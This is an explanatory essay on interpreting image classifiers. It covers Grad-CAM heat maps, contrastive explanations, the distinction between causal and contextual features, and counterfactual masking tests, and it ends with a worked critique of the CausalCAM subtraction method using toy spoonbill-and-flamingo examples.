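# Separating causal from contextual features in explanations of image classifiers, and testing the result with counterfactuals

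## What a heat map shows, and what it means to call a feature causal

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as species of bird, or the presence or absence of a disease on a scan. Modern classifiers are neural networks that learn their parameters, often many millions of them, from labelled examples. Nobody can tell why a classifier made a decision just by reading its parameters, so researchers have built methods that explain one decision at a time. Many of these methods produce a heat map, also called a saliency map or attribution map, which is a picture the size of the input that scores each region for its importance to the classifier's output.

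A heat map may mark a region as important because the classifier's decision would change without it, or only because the region tends to appear alongside the object. Telling these cases apart requires a careful definition of "cause".

### From pixels to a Grad-CAM map

A convolutional network slides small filters over an image and records how strongly each location responds to each filter. The grid of responses to one filter is an activation map, and each map occupies one channel of its layer. Early layers respond to edges and colours, later ones to larger patterns such as parts of objects. The grids shrink along the way: in VGG-16, a classifier that many of the experiments in this field use, the last convolutional layer has only 14 × 14 cells. From these last maps the network computes a raw score for every class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $y^1, y^2, \dots$ into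 probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{y^c}}{\sum_j e^{y^j}}$$

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities where they were. Only the differences count.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced the heat map of that name, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping. One picks a class $c$ and computes the gradient of its logit with respect to every cell of every activation map $A^k$, that is, how fast the logit would rise if the activation in that cell rose a little. Averaging over the $Z$ cells of a map gives one weight per channel:

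$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The heat map is the weighted sum of the activation maps, with negative values set to zero (the ReLU operation):

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues set the negative values to zero because they wanted to keep only features that count in favour of the class. They then stretched the coarse grid to the size of the image.

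The method computes a heat map from the logit of a single class, without using the logits of the other classes or removing anything from the image. A high score means that a region strongly activates a channel with a steep slope. Finding out whether the decision would change without that region requires a separate calculation.

### Spoonbill or flamingo

The two calculations can give different results. In *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks*, AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2022) imagine a network that correctly recognises a spoonbill, a wading bird with a flat beak and a pink body. The heat map for the question "Why spoonbill?" covers the head and the body. But flamingos have a body of the same shape and colour, so the researchers do not call these features causal.

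In a numerical example, the image consists of two patches, a flat beak and a pink body, and each excites one channel with activation 1. Spoonbills and flamingos share the pink body. Each logit is a weighted sum of the two activations. The weights for beak and body are (2, 1) for spoonbill and (−2, 1) for flamingo. Masking a patch sets its activation to 0.

| Image | Spoonbill logit | Flamingo logit | Probability of spoonbill |
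|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 3 | −1 | 0.98 |
| Body masked | 2 | −2 | 0.98 |
| Beak masked | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Both masked | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

In a network this simple, the gradient of the spoonbill logit with respect to each feature is that feature's weight, so Grad-CAM for spoonbill scores the beak 2 and the body 1. On the map, the body looks half as important as the beak. But masking the body leaves the spoonbill probability at 0.98, while masking the beak lowers it to 0.5. The body raises the spoonbill logit by 1, as the map implies, but it also raises the flamingo logit by 1, and the softmax cancels the two.

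Whether a feature affects a decision also depends on the alternative classes. If we add a third class, fox, whose logit is always 0, the body is no longer irrelevant. The probability of spoonbill for the whole image is now 0.94, and masking the body lowers it to 0.87, because a pink body is evidence against a fox. The Grad-CAM scores for spoonbill are still 2 and 1, because a map made from one logit can't reflect a change in the other classes.

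### What makes it a waterbird, and what makes the model answer "waterbird"

Calling a feature "causal" can mean that it makes the object what it is or that it produces the model's output. These two meanings are easy to confuse.

Water behind a bird is the standard example of a feature that can be context for the object but a cause of the network's answer. In Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues made by pasting cut-out birds onto photographs of places, 95% of the waterbirds in the training data appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land, according to *Just Train Twice* (2021). A lake is not part of what defines a gull, so water is context for the question about the object. But a network can label 95% of these training pictures correctly from the background alone, and if it has learnt to do so, water is a cause of its answer. A feature that predicts the label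 in the training data without defining the class is called a shortcut.

Models trained on ordinary photographs also rely on the background, though less heavily. Across 35 models, *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) found that removing an object's natural surroundings lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 percentage points. When only the background was left, the right class was still among a model's five best guesses in up to about 40% of cases. This reliance varies by class. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) identifies classes that several networks recognise from the background largely without the object, including animals tied to a habitat, such as the jacamar and the European fire salamander, and artefacts such as the soup bowl.

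*Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) illustrates the same distinction with a barometer. Moving the needle does not change the weather, but seeing the needle may well cause someone to pack an umbrella. In the paper's terms, a visual cause is always the cause of a behaviour in some perceiving system, which can be a classifier.

When does the answer to one question also answer the other? Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, define the model intervention effect of a feature as the change in the predicted probability when that feature goes from absent to present and all others keep their values. In a model that predicts drownings from ice-cream sales the effect is not zero, though ice cream drowns nobody. They prove that a non-zero average effect picks out exactly the direct causes of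 the outcome in the world, provided that:

- no relevant variable is unobserved;
- no feature in the model is a consequence of the outcome;
- the dependences in the data match those in the underlying causal structure;
- the model reproduces the conditional probabilities in the data precisely.

A classifier that relies on the water in Waterbirds violates the last condition. The bird alone determines the label, so the output of a model with exactly the right probabilities would not depend on the water when the bird is visible. If masking the water changes the output, the change reflects a defect in the model and is not evidence about birds.

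### Causal by location and causal by effect

The literature on images uses "causal" and "context" in at least two ways, and much confusion comes from shifting between them.

*Discovering Causal Signals in Images* (Lopez-Paz, Nishihara and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes object features, which activate mostly inside the box around the object, from context features, which activate mostly outside it. It separately distinguishes causal from anticausal features, where "causal" refers to the scene in the world. A causal feature causes the object to be present, as asphalt does for a car. An anticausal feature results from the object's presence, as a car's wheels or shadow do.

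Because they kept the two distinctions apart, they could test how one relates to the other. They trained a network on synthetic data to guess from a scatterplot which of two variables is the cause, then applied it to 512 image features and 20 object categories. In all 20 categories, the features ranked most anticausal changed more when the object was erased than the features ranked most causal. They found no consistent relation between context features and causal features. So in this vocabulary, the features on an object's body tend to be effects of its presence, which is nearly the reverse of what the phrase "causal features of a car" suggests.

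Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2021), in *Extracting Causal Visual Features for Limited Label Classification*, cite that work for a view they reject, that causal features lie within the body of the object and context features around it. This view mislabels the object–context distinction as a causal one. They instead define a feature as causal if its presence makes the decision $P$ more likely and its absence makes it less likely, wherever in the image it sits. Context features let one tell $P$ from a contrast class $Q$, "without necessarily causing $P$".

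The definition by effect is more useful for explaining a classifier because an experiment on the classifier can check it. A feature's location is not even a reliable guide to whether the model uses the surroundings. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) reports that ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, keeps only 66% of its full-image accuracy in an object-retrieval task when it receives the object's pixels alone. In the deep layers, each cell draws on much of the image, so a feature at the object's position also carries information from its surroundings. Grad-CAM uses activations from those layers, so a bright spot on the bird may be partly due to the lake.

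Under the contrastive definition of context, a feature can be both contextual and causal. In the toy example, the flat beak is a context feature because it distinguishes a spoonbill from a flamingo, and it is causal because it is the only feature whose removal changes the answer. The phrase "without necessarily causing" allows this overlap, but any method that subtracts contrast features from a Grad-CAM map must somehow keep the beak.

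### Observing, intervening, and asking what would have happened

Correlation describes which things occur together in observed data. To intervene is to change one thing deliberately, hold the rest fixed, and see what follows. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the usual notation for this distinction. $P(Y \mid X=x)$ is the probability of $Y$ among cases where $X$ is observed to equal $x$, and $P(Y \mid do(X=x))$ is the probability of $Y$ when someone sets $X$ to $x$.

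A feature's correlation with a classifier's answers can differ greatly from its effect on them. Suppose a version of Waterbirds has as many waterbirds as landbirds, and a network classifies every picture correctly using only the bird. The network answers "waterbird" for 95% of the pictures with water in them, because 95% of those pictures contain a waterbird. If we paste water behind every bird in the collection, the share of "waterbird" answers is 50%, the same as with land behind every bird. Tallying answers against the original backgrounds could not reliably show that the network ignores the water, but swapping the backgrounds does.

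Chalupka and colleagues built a case of this kind with black-and-white images. A hidden variable $H_1$ adds a vertical bar to the image and also makes a certain behaviour more likely by a route outside the image. A second hidden variable adds a horizontal bar, and seeing that bar makes the behaviour more likely. Both bars predict the behaviour equally well, but painting a horizontal bar into an image changes the behaviour, while painting a vertical one does not. They define a visual cause by this operation, which changes the pixels but not what produced them.

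Counterfactuals go further and concern a particular case: given that the model labeled *this* picture a spoonbill, how would it have labeled the picture had the beak been missing? In most sciences nobody can observe the answer, since a patient, for example, cannot both take a drug and not take it. With a trained classifier, anyone with access can observe it by running the model again on an edited copy, because the parameters are fixed and the output depends only on the pixels. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes the large family of explanation methods that delete parts of the input as doing this only by subtraction. It also specifies that the causality in question is between the input and the model, because causes in the world are hard to infer from observational data.

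In their 2021 paper, Prabhushankar and AlRegib avoid interventions because these can be "long, complex, unethical or impossible", as with CT scans of COVID-19 patients. They rely instead on what they call observed causality, which draws on passive observation. Their objection is sound for the patient, since nobody may alter a person's lungs to see how the network responds, but it is much weaker against editing the scan file. Lopez-Paz and colleagues make the same distinction when they note that blacking out pixels does not intervene on the scene in the picture. It does intervene on the classifier's input, which is the right target for a question about the model.

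Prabhushankar and AlRegib have since become more cautious about the word "causal". Their 2022 article classifies Grad-CAM as "observed correlation", and their lecture *Causality and Visual Explainability* (2023) states that "explanations do not highlight causal features". The lecture also gives a better reason why intervening on images is hard. It lists beak, neck, legs, feathers, water and grass among the features that might account for the label "spoonbill", but no fixed set of pixels makes up "beak" across images. An experimenter can therefore edit any pixel and still not know whether the edit changed one feature and held the others fixed.

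### Necessary and sufficient regions

When parts of an image are masked to test a classifier, its decision can depend on a region in two senses. The region is sufficient if the model's answer stays the same when everything else is masked, and necessary if masking the region changes the answer.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) makes this exact. Let $f(x)$ be the model's output for image $x$, and let $f_S(x)$ be its average output when the features in the set $S$ keep their values and a reference distribution supplies all the others. With nothing kept, the average is a baseline, $f_\emptyset(x)$. For a distance $\rho$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$, and with $S_c$ for everything outside $S$:

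$$S \text{ is sufficient if } \rho\big(f(x), f_S(x)\big) \le \epsilon, \qquad S \text{ is necessary if } \rho\big(f_{S_c}(x), f_\emptyset(x)\big) \le \epsilon$$

This form of necessity is stricter than the everyday one, because removing the region must take the output all the way to the baseline, not just change the answer.

In the toy example, with blank patches as the reference, the baseline is 0.50. The beak alone gives 0.98, the same as the whole image, and the image without the beak gives 0.50. The beak is therefore both sufficient and necessary, and the body is neither. A feature can be sufficient without being necessary when the image repeats the same evidence. If a second beak is added in its own patch, either beak alone gives 0.98, so each is sufficient (with a tolerance of 0.02), but neither is necessary, because the other remains when one is removed. A search for a small sufficient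 region would return one beak and miss the other. To address this, the 2024 paper minimises a weighted average of the two distances, which favours sets that are both sufficient and necessary.

Both notions can also be defined over many inputs, where the difference between observing a feature and setting it matters again. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) notes that the sufficiency of $x$ for $y$ can be measured by the conditional probability $P(y \mid x)$. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) instead uses the probability of the output after intervening to set the feature. For the network that uses only the bird, water would score 0.95 as a sufficient condition for "waterbird" by the first measure and 0.50, the share of waterbirds in the collection, by the second.

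### Faithful, plausible, and how to test the difference

An explanation can look right without showing what a model relies on. Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. The paper is about language models, but its terms carry over unchanged, and *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies them to models that take both images and text.

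Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in a test of faithfulness, a stricter rule than much of the field follows. People who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation, so their approval can measure only plausibility. Labels supplied by people are suspect for the same reason. A heat map that highlights the bird looks better than one that highlights the lake, but if the network uses the lake, the second map is the faithful one. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no explanation to be faithful without exception, and they ask for faithfulness to be measured in degrees rather than judged as all or nothing.

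By this standard, the original evidence for Grad-CAM is of two kinds. One experiment tested what the visualisations convey to people. It asked 43 online workers which of two objects in a photograph a visualisation depicted. They were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, a sharper variant, and 44% with an older method, guided backpropagation. To test faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues compared the maps with occlusion, which masks patches of the image and records the change in the network's score. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation with occlusion was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM did better, but its correlation was still far from 1, which would mean perfect agreement.

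Even when a heat map agrees perfectly with the effects of masking, the agreement may depend on which output is measured. In the toy example, masking the beak lowers the spoonbill *logit* by 2 and masking the body lowers it by 1, which matches the Grad-CAM scores exactly. But the spoonbill probability drops by 0.48 when the beak is masked and by 0 when the body is masked, so the same map fails the test if we measure probability instead.

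In the best-known example from the Grad-CAM paper, a network trained to tell doctors from nurses reached only 82% accuracy at test time. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and in the training pictures 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After female doctors and male nurses were added, with the class sizes kept the same, the retrained network reached 90% on a more balanced test set. The heat maps were useful here because they suggested that something correlated with gender was misleading the network, and the retraining result supported this. But that result doesn't show whether the cause was the hair, the face or something else that the maps missed.

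One could settle that by editing only the hair in a photograph and checking whether the output changes from "nurse" to "doctor". In a counterfactual test like this, one changes the feature that an explanation points to and checks whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the simplest form for heat maps, in which erasing the parts with the highest scores should change the decision and erasing those with the lowest should not. Deletion and insertion scores are routine measurements based on this idea.

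However, whatever fills the removed region can also affect the network's output. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* gives an example with a photograph of a spider in its web. In the original photograph, the network labeled the patches on the spider "garden spider" and the background patches "spider web". When the researchers covered the spider with a mask, the background patches changed to "garden spider". When they instead painted the spider out so that only web remained, the patches went back to "spider web". Placing the same mask over this spiderless picture changed the patches to "garden spider" again. This is only one image, but the mask's outline is the most likely cause, since there was no spider under the mask the second time.

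## Splitting a Grad-CAM map by subtracting contrast features

Grad-CAM uses the logit of only one class, so it gives a spoonbill's pink body a high score even when the only other possible answer is "flamingo". The natural fix is to bring a second class into the calculation, which a group at Georgia Tech did in 2020. A year later, two of its members, Prabhushankar and AlRegib, tried to use contrasts between classes to estimate the context features in a Grad-CAM map, so that they could subtract them and keep the causal ones. The 2020 method holds up well under analysis, but the 2021 method has serious problems.

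### A heat map for two classes

In *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020) try to answer questions of the form "Why P, rather than Q?", where P is the class the network predicted and Q, the contrast class, is any class it has learnt.

Their method starts from a loss, the number that training makes smaller. A loss measures how far a network's output is from a target, and in training the target is the correct label. Prabhushankar and colleagues keep the picture of P but set the target to Q. The gradient of this loss, which they write $J(P,Q)$, then describes what would have to change for the network to answer Q. The remaining steps are those of Grad-CAM. Averaging the gradient over each activation map gives one weight per channel,

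$$\beta_k^{Q} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial J(P,Q)}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

and the contrast map is the weighted sum of the activation maps, stretched to the size of the image.

For classifiers they chose the cross-entropy loss, which for a softmax output is $-\log p_Q$. Differentiating it shows what the weights contain. With $\alpha_k^c$ for the ordinary Grad-CAM weight of class $c$,

$$\beta_k^{Q} = \sum_c p_c\,\alpha_k^c - \alpha_k^Q$$

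If the network is nearly certain of P, the sum is close to $\alpha_k^P$, so the contrast weight is close to $\alpha_k^P - \alpha_k^Q$. With only two classes, the contrast weight is exactly $p_P(\alpha_k^P - \alpha_k^Q)$. The contrast map is therefore, to a good approximation, the result of subtracting the Grad-CAM weights of Q from those of P. Later methods subtract class explanations explicitly. For example, Wang and Wang's weighted contrast, which *Reproducibility review of “Why Not Other Classes?”* (2025) examines, subtracts a weighted sum of the other classes' explanations from the explanation of the chosen class.

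A positive weight marks a channel that makes Q less likely as its activation rises. This holds only if the gradient of the loss is used without reversing its sign, as in the code of *Homework Assignment # 7* (Yu, 2022), a student's solution to a Georgia Tech course exercise. The 2021 method depends on this sign convention.

In the toy example from the previous section, the Grad-CAM weights for beak and body are (2, 1) for spoonbill, (−2, 1) for flamingo and (0, 0) for fox. With all three classes present, the contrast weights are:

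| Question | Beak | Body |
|---|---|---|
| Why spoonbill? (Grad-CAM) | 2 | 1 |
| Why spoonbill, rather than flamingo? | 3.84 | −0.05 |
| Why spoonbill, rather than fox? | 1.84 | 0.95 |

Setting negative values to zero removes the body from the flamingo map, but the body reappears when the alternative is a fox. Both results agree with the masking calculations, in which the body made no difference when a flamingo was the only alternative but made some difference when a fox was also possible. If spoonbill and flamingo are the only classes, the weights are 3.93 and exactly 0.

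### What the contrast maps showed

In the 2020 paper's spoonbill picture, Grad-CAM highlights the body, and the contrast with a flamingo highlights the neck. Prabhushankar and colleagues explain that a flamingo has a long S-shaped neck, which a spoonbill lacks.

Their second example is a photograph of a dog and a cat that VGG-16 classifies as a bull-mastiff. The Grad-CAM map covers the dog's face. Boxers are a similar breed, and the contrast map for "Why bull-mastiff, rather than boxer?" marks the snout. Prabhushankar and colleagues computed a contrast map for each of the other 999 classes VGG-16 has learnt. Most of these maps highlight the dog's face again, as Grad-CAM does, because most of the classes are things like golf balls and minibuses. A channel that responds to a dog's face probably has little effect on the minibus logit, so the formula would have little to subtract.

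They also tried setting Q equal to P. The loss is then the training loss with P as the correct label, and its gradient highlights whatever keeps the predicted probability of P below 1. In the bull-mastiff picture, it highlights the cat.

The contrasts looked sensible on more specialised images too. A map contrasting a convertible with a coupé marked the roof. On a "no right turn" sign, the map marked the place where the bottom of the arrow is missing. On underground images from seismic surveys, a map contrasting a fault (a break in the rock) with a salt dome followed the line of the fault.

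These examples show that the maps change with the question, and that people can often find a reason for the change. They do not show that the network relied on the neck or the roof, because nobody removed either to see whether the answer changed. People can also find such reasons rather easily. In the lecture *Visual Explanations II*, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2023) label one traffic-sign map "not human interpretable", then explain that only this sign has a straight bottom-left edge, which is enough to rule out a stop sign. That may well be right, but confirming it would require editing the sign. When Yu asked VGG-16 why another spoonbill was not a flamingo, the map highlighted the body, whereas the 2020 example had highlighted the neck. This is not a contradiction, since two photographs can differ, but it does mean that "the neck" is an answer about one picture and not a general account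 of how VGG-16 separates the two birds.

One further application needs more caution than the 2020 paper gives it. The same technique works for a network that outputs a number, such as a score for image quality. Prabhushankar and colleagues took a photograph of a lighthouse, damaged by compression, that such a network scored at 0.58, and used the squared error as the loss. For "Why 0.58, rather than 0.75?", the map marked distortions in the lighthouse. For "rather than 1?", it also marked the cliff and parts of the sky. They read this as a difference in what the network holds against the picture at each level of quality. But the gradient of a squared error is

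$$\frac{\partial (P-Q)^2}{\partial A_{ij}^k} = 2(P-Q)\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

and Q appears only in the factor in front. Moving Q from 0.75 to 1 multiplies every value on the map by 0.42/0.17, about 2.5, and leaves the pattern unchanged. Since they displayed the maps without normalising them, the cliff and sky may simply have become bright enough to see. This network does score an image patch by patch, and if they compared each patch's own score with Q, the factor would vary from patch to patch and the pattern could really change.

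### Three questions, and what "observed" means

AlRegib and Prabhushankar later arranged heat maps by the question they answer:

| Question | Name for the answer | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Why P? | Observed correlation | Logit of P (Grad-CAM) |
| What if not P? | Observed counterfactual | Logit of P, sign reversed |
| Why P, rather than Q? | Observed contrastive explanation | Loss between P and Q |

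For the picture of the dog and the cat, the first map highlights the dog's face, the second highlights the cat, and the third highlights the jowls and the cat. AlRegib and Prabhushankar imagine a child who has never heard of spoonbills asking "Why spoonbill?", and an ornithologist, who knows that flamingos are also pink and round, asking why the bird is a spoonbill rather than a flamingo. In the lecture's version, the ornithologist also notices that the map leaves out the legs and concludes that the network has not learned how the two birds' legs differ.

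They call the answers "observed" because the network has already made its decision and nobody edits the image. The names can be misleading because a correlation is a statistic over many cases, whereas Grad-CAM uses one image. Its gradient measures how the logit would respond if one activation rose slightly while the others in that layer stayed fixed. That is closer to a very small intervention inside the network than to a correlation. Because the change is so small, the gradient may not predict what happens when a whole beak disappears.

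"Observed counterfactual" is an even greater overstatement of what the method shows. Reversing the sign of the gradients highlights whatever lowers the bull-mastiff logit, which in this picture is the cat. It is reasonable to guess that the network would predict a breed of cat if the dog were gone, but the method leaves the dog in the picture. Testing this guess requires painting out the dog and running the network again.

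AlRegib and Prabhushankar also argue that the three questions together make an explanation complete. With only two classes, P and Q, the probabilities add up to 1. They split each probability into a part involving the features behind that answer and a part involving all other features, then assign the resulting terms to the three kinds of map. This split is valid for any set of features. If we replace "the features behind the answer P" with a patch of sky, the terms still add up to 1. So the argument cannot show that the three maps have found the right features, or that nothing is missing.

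The 2021 method relies on observed causality, which avoids interventions because they can be impossible or unethical on patients. Masking a scan changes only the model's input, so that objection doesn't apply to it. Prabhushankar and AlRegib tested the 2021 maps by masking scans and running the network on what was left, and if that is acceptable for testing a proposed cause, there is no ethical reason to avoid masking when looking for one.

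In their 2023 lecture on causality, Prabhushankar and AlRegib add that there is no simple way to intervene on one feature and leave the rest alone, because a neural network is not a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that state how each variable depends on the others. But a trained network is itself a set of equations, and anyone who has its parameters can overwrite any activation and compute the consequences. The remaining problem is that no fixed set of pixels makes up "beak". Gradient-based methods have the same problem because they too must work with channels and pixels.

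### Subtracting the context

The 2021 method, which the same lecture calls CausalCAM, assumes that a Grad-CAM map mixes two sets of features. For a prediction P, let $C$ be the set of causal features, $B$ the set of context features and $G$ the set that Grad-CAM highlights. The assumption is that

$$G = C \cup B$$

so that every highlighted feature is causal, contextual or both. The target is $C \setminus B$, the causal features that are not also context. Taking $B$ away from the union leaves exactly this set:

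$$C \setminus B = (C \cup B) \setminus B = G \setminus B$$

Grad-CAM supplies $G$, so what remains is to find $B$. Because their definition of context features relies on a contrast class, Prabhushankar and AlRegib turned to contrast maps. They consider a network with two outputs, one for P and one for Q, and backpropagate a loss with three different targets:

| Target for (P, Q) | Question | What the map should contain |
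|---|---|---|
| [1, 1] | Why P or Q? | Everything that could lead to either answer |
| [0, 0] | Why neither P nor Q? | Features that make neither answer more likely |
| [1, 0] | Why not P with 100% confidence? | Causal features that the network has not fully resolved |

Calling these maps $M_{11}$, $M_{00}$ and $M_{10}$, they estimate the context as

$$B = M_{11} - M_{00} - M_{10}$$

One starts with all the features, takes away those that support neither class, then takes away the unresolved causal ones, and what is left should be context. Substituting this into the previous formula gives

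$$C \setminus B = G - \big[M_{11} - M_{00} - M_{10}\big]$$

The program does not subtract finished maps. It combines the channel weights first and makes a single map from the result. If $\alpha_k$ is the Grad-CAM weight of channel $k$, and $\alpha_k^{11}$, $\alpha_k^{00}$ and $\alpha_k^{10}$ are the normalised weights from the three losses, the final formula is

$$C \setminus B = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k -\big[\alpha_k - \alpha_k^{11} + \alpha_k^{00} + \alpha_k^{10}\big]A^k\Big)$$

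In machine learning, an ensemble usually means several models that vote or whose outputs are averaged. CausalCAM is an ensemble only in the sense that it combines several maps, all from one image and one network, using the set operations of union, intersection and complement. AlRegib and Prabhushankar call the method an "explanatory bootstrap", meaning that it combines several explanation methods to make a new one. The term is unrelated to the statistical bootstrap, which resamples data. Prabhushankar's doctoral thesis, *Contrastive Reasoning in Neural Networks* (2021), which lists the modelling of causal and context features among its applications, similarly distinguishes this work from contrastive learning. Contrastive learning compares different pieces of data, while this work contrasts different decisions about the same image.

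### Why the method is for few classes

With two classes, the method needs four backward passes, one for the logit and one for each of the three targets. Prabhushankar and AlRegib describe this as going through the power set of the classes (every possible combination), which they say takes $2^N$ passes for $N$ classes. Ten classes would need 1,024 passes, and for the 1,000 classes of VGG-16 the number of passes has 302 digits. They therefore recommend the method only when there are few classes, as in a diagnosis that is either positive or negative. The phrase "limited label" in their paper's title means few classes, not few labelled images.

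The cost is not really the obstacle, however. Any loss depends on the activations only through the logits, so the chain rule gives its channel weights as a weighted sum of the Grad-CAM weights of the individual classes:

$$\alpha_k^{\text{loss}} = \sum_c \frac{\partial J}{\partial y^c}\,\alpha_k^c$$

One backward pass per class supplies all the $\alpha_k^c$, and the rest is simple arithmetic. Two classes need two passes instead of four, and ten classes need ten instead of 1,024. The method is limited to two classes by the lack of a rule for three or more, rather than by the number of passes. The formula gives the maps to add and subtract for classes P and Q, but the derivation doesn't extend it to the 1,024 combinations of ten classes.

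The 2023 lecture hints at another method, which is to keep only the regions where the contrast maps overlap. For one picture of a spoonbill, Prabhushankar and AlRegib show the regions that answer "Why not flamingo?", "Why not crane?", "Why not fox?" and "Why not Band-Aid?", and point out that the relevant ones overlap. This method would need only $N-1$ contrast maps. But it would define a causal feature as one that counts against every alternative, and in the toy example with a fox it would drop the body, even though the body affects the answer.

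### Do the sets work out?

We can check the derivation on the toy example, where we know which features matter. With spoonbill and flamingo as the only classes, the beak is both causal and contextual by the 2021 definitions, and the body is neither. So $C$ and $B$ each contain only the beak, while the Grad-CAM map contains the beak and the body.

The first assumption fails because Grad-CAM highlights a feature that is in neither $C$ nor $B$. Grad-CAM responds to anything that raises the spoonbill logit, even if it raises the flamingo logit just as much. The subtraction also fails. Even with perfect knowledge of the context features, subtracting $B$ from $G$ removes the beak, the only feature the decision depends on, and leaves the body, which does not affect the decision.

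$B$ could instead be defined to include the body, as a feature that accompanies the spoonbill without causing the answer. This fits an everyday meaning of "context", and the subtraction then works. But contrast maps would be the wrong way to estimate this $B$, because a contrast with flamingo leaves out the body, which the two birds share.

There is a second problem, in the formula for $B$. Consider any feature that Grad-CAM highlights, and suppose that each of the three contrast maps contains what it should. The feature supports P, so it belongs to $M_{11}$, the features that could lead to P or Q, and it does not belong to $M_{00}$, the features that support neither. It therefore counts as context unless it also belongs to $M_{10}$. Subtracting the context from the Grad-CAM map leaves only the features that do belong to $M_{10}$:

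$$G \setminus B = G \cap M_{10}$$

The maps for "P or Q" and "neither P nor Q" no longer affect the result, so the method finds the causal features only if the map for "Why not P with 100% confidence?" already highlights them. The 2020 experiment gives little reason to expect this. In that experiment, the map for the same question about the bull-mastiff highlighted the cat, which is evidence *against* a bull-mastiff. The Grad-CAM map for that picture covers the dog's face, so the two maps would barely overlap.

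### What the weights do instead

The program, though, adds and subtracts channel weights, which vary in size and sign. Subtracting a weight twice removes twice as much, whereas removing a feature from a set twice is the same as removing it once. We therefore can't infer what the weighted formula produces from the failure of the set formula. We would also need to know which loss the method uses and which sign the Grad-CAM term should have, and the 2021 paper leaves both open.

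The minus in front of the bracket makes the sign of the Grad-CAM term unclear. Prabhushankar and AlRegib explain the minus by saying that gradients point away from the minimum. This makes sense for a loss, where lower is better and reversing the gradient shows what would bring the output closer to the target. But Grad-CAM uses the gradient of a logit, where higher is better and no reversal is needed, so the formula as printed gives the Grad-CAM term the wrong sign. If they instead meant every term to be the gradient of a loss, $\alpha_k$ enters the bracket with its sign reversed and the outer minus restores it.

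As for the loss, sigmoid cross-entropy is the most natural candidate. It treats the two outputs as separate yes-or-no questions, so the targets [1, 1] and [0, 0] make sense. Its derivative with respect to each logit is $\sigma_c - t_c$, where $t_c$ is the target for class $c$ and $\sigma_c = 1/(1+e^{-y^c})$. Without normalisation, the three sets of weights are

$$\begin{aligned}
\alpha_k^{11} &= (\sigma_P - 1)\,\alpha_k^P + (\sigma_Q - 1)\,\alpha_k^Q\\
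\alpha_k^{00} &= \sigma_P\,\alpha_k^P + \sigma_Q\,\alpha_k^Q\\
\alpha_k^{10} &= (\sigma_P - 1)\,\alpha_k^P + \sigma_Q\,\alpha_k^Q
\end{aligned}$$

Putting these into the formula as printed, with $\alpha_k = \alpha_k^P$, gives the channel weight

$$-\big[(1+\sigma_P)\,\alpha_k^P + (1+\sigma_Q)\,\alpha_k^Q\big]$$

This can be positive only for a channel that lowers at least one of the two logits, and it is largest for channels that lower both. With the sign of the Grad-CAM term reversed, the weight becomes

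$$(1-\sigma_P)\,\alpha_k^P - (1+\sigma_Q)\,\alpha_k^Q$$

The other obvious candidate is softmax cross-entropy, the loss in Yu's code for the 2020 contrast map. It fits the targets badly because softmax probabilities always add up to 1, so the output can never reach [1, 1] or [0, 0]. For [0, 0], the loss is zero whatever the network outputs, so the "Why neither P nor Q?" map would be blank for every image. A program would still run with these targets without raising an error.

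In the toy example the logits are 3 for spoonbill and −1 for flamingo, so $\sigma_P = 0.95$ and $\sigma_Q = 0.27$. The following results are a calculation on that example and do not come from the 2021 paper:

| Loss | Grad-CAM term | Beak | Body | What the map shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | As printed | −1.37 | −3.22 | Nothing |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | Sign reversed | 2.63 | −1.22 | Beak |
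| Softmax cross-entropy | As printed | 1.93 | −1.00 | Beak |
| Softmax cross-entropy | Sign reversed | 5.93 | 1.00 | Beak and body |

The paper does not state which loss or sign it uses, and these choices determine whether the method finds the right feature, finds both features, or produces an empty map. Reversing the sign makes the method work with one loss but fail with another. A squared error on the raw logits gives an empty map with either sign.

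Normalisation matters less here. The paper does not specify how to normalise the contrast weights, but a simple option is to divide each set by its largest absolute value. With sigmoid cross-entropy, the weights for beak and body are then −1.00 and −2.81 as printed, and 3.00 and −0.81 with the sign reversed, so the same features remain. In a real network with hundreds of channels, normalisation could have a larger effect, since it changes the weight of each of the three contrasts relative to the Grad-CAM term.

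Only the code that produced the published maps would show which version Prabhushankar and AlRegib used. That code presumably did not produce empty maps, because they show CausalCAM maps of CT scans and report results with them. The repositories listed with the 2020 paper and the 2022 article accompany other papers, and Yu's notebook covers only Grad-CAM and the 2020 contrast map. Anyone reproducing CausalCAM from the formula has to choose a loss and a sign, and should report both.

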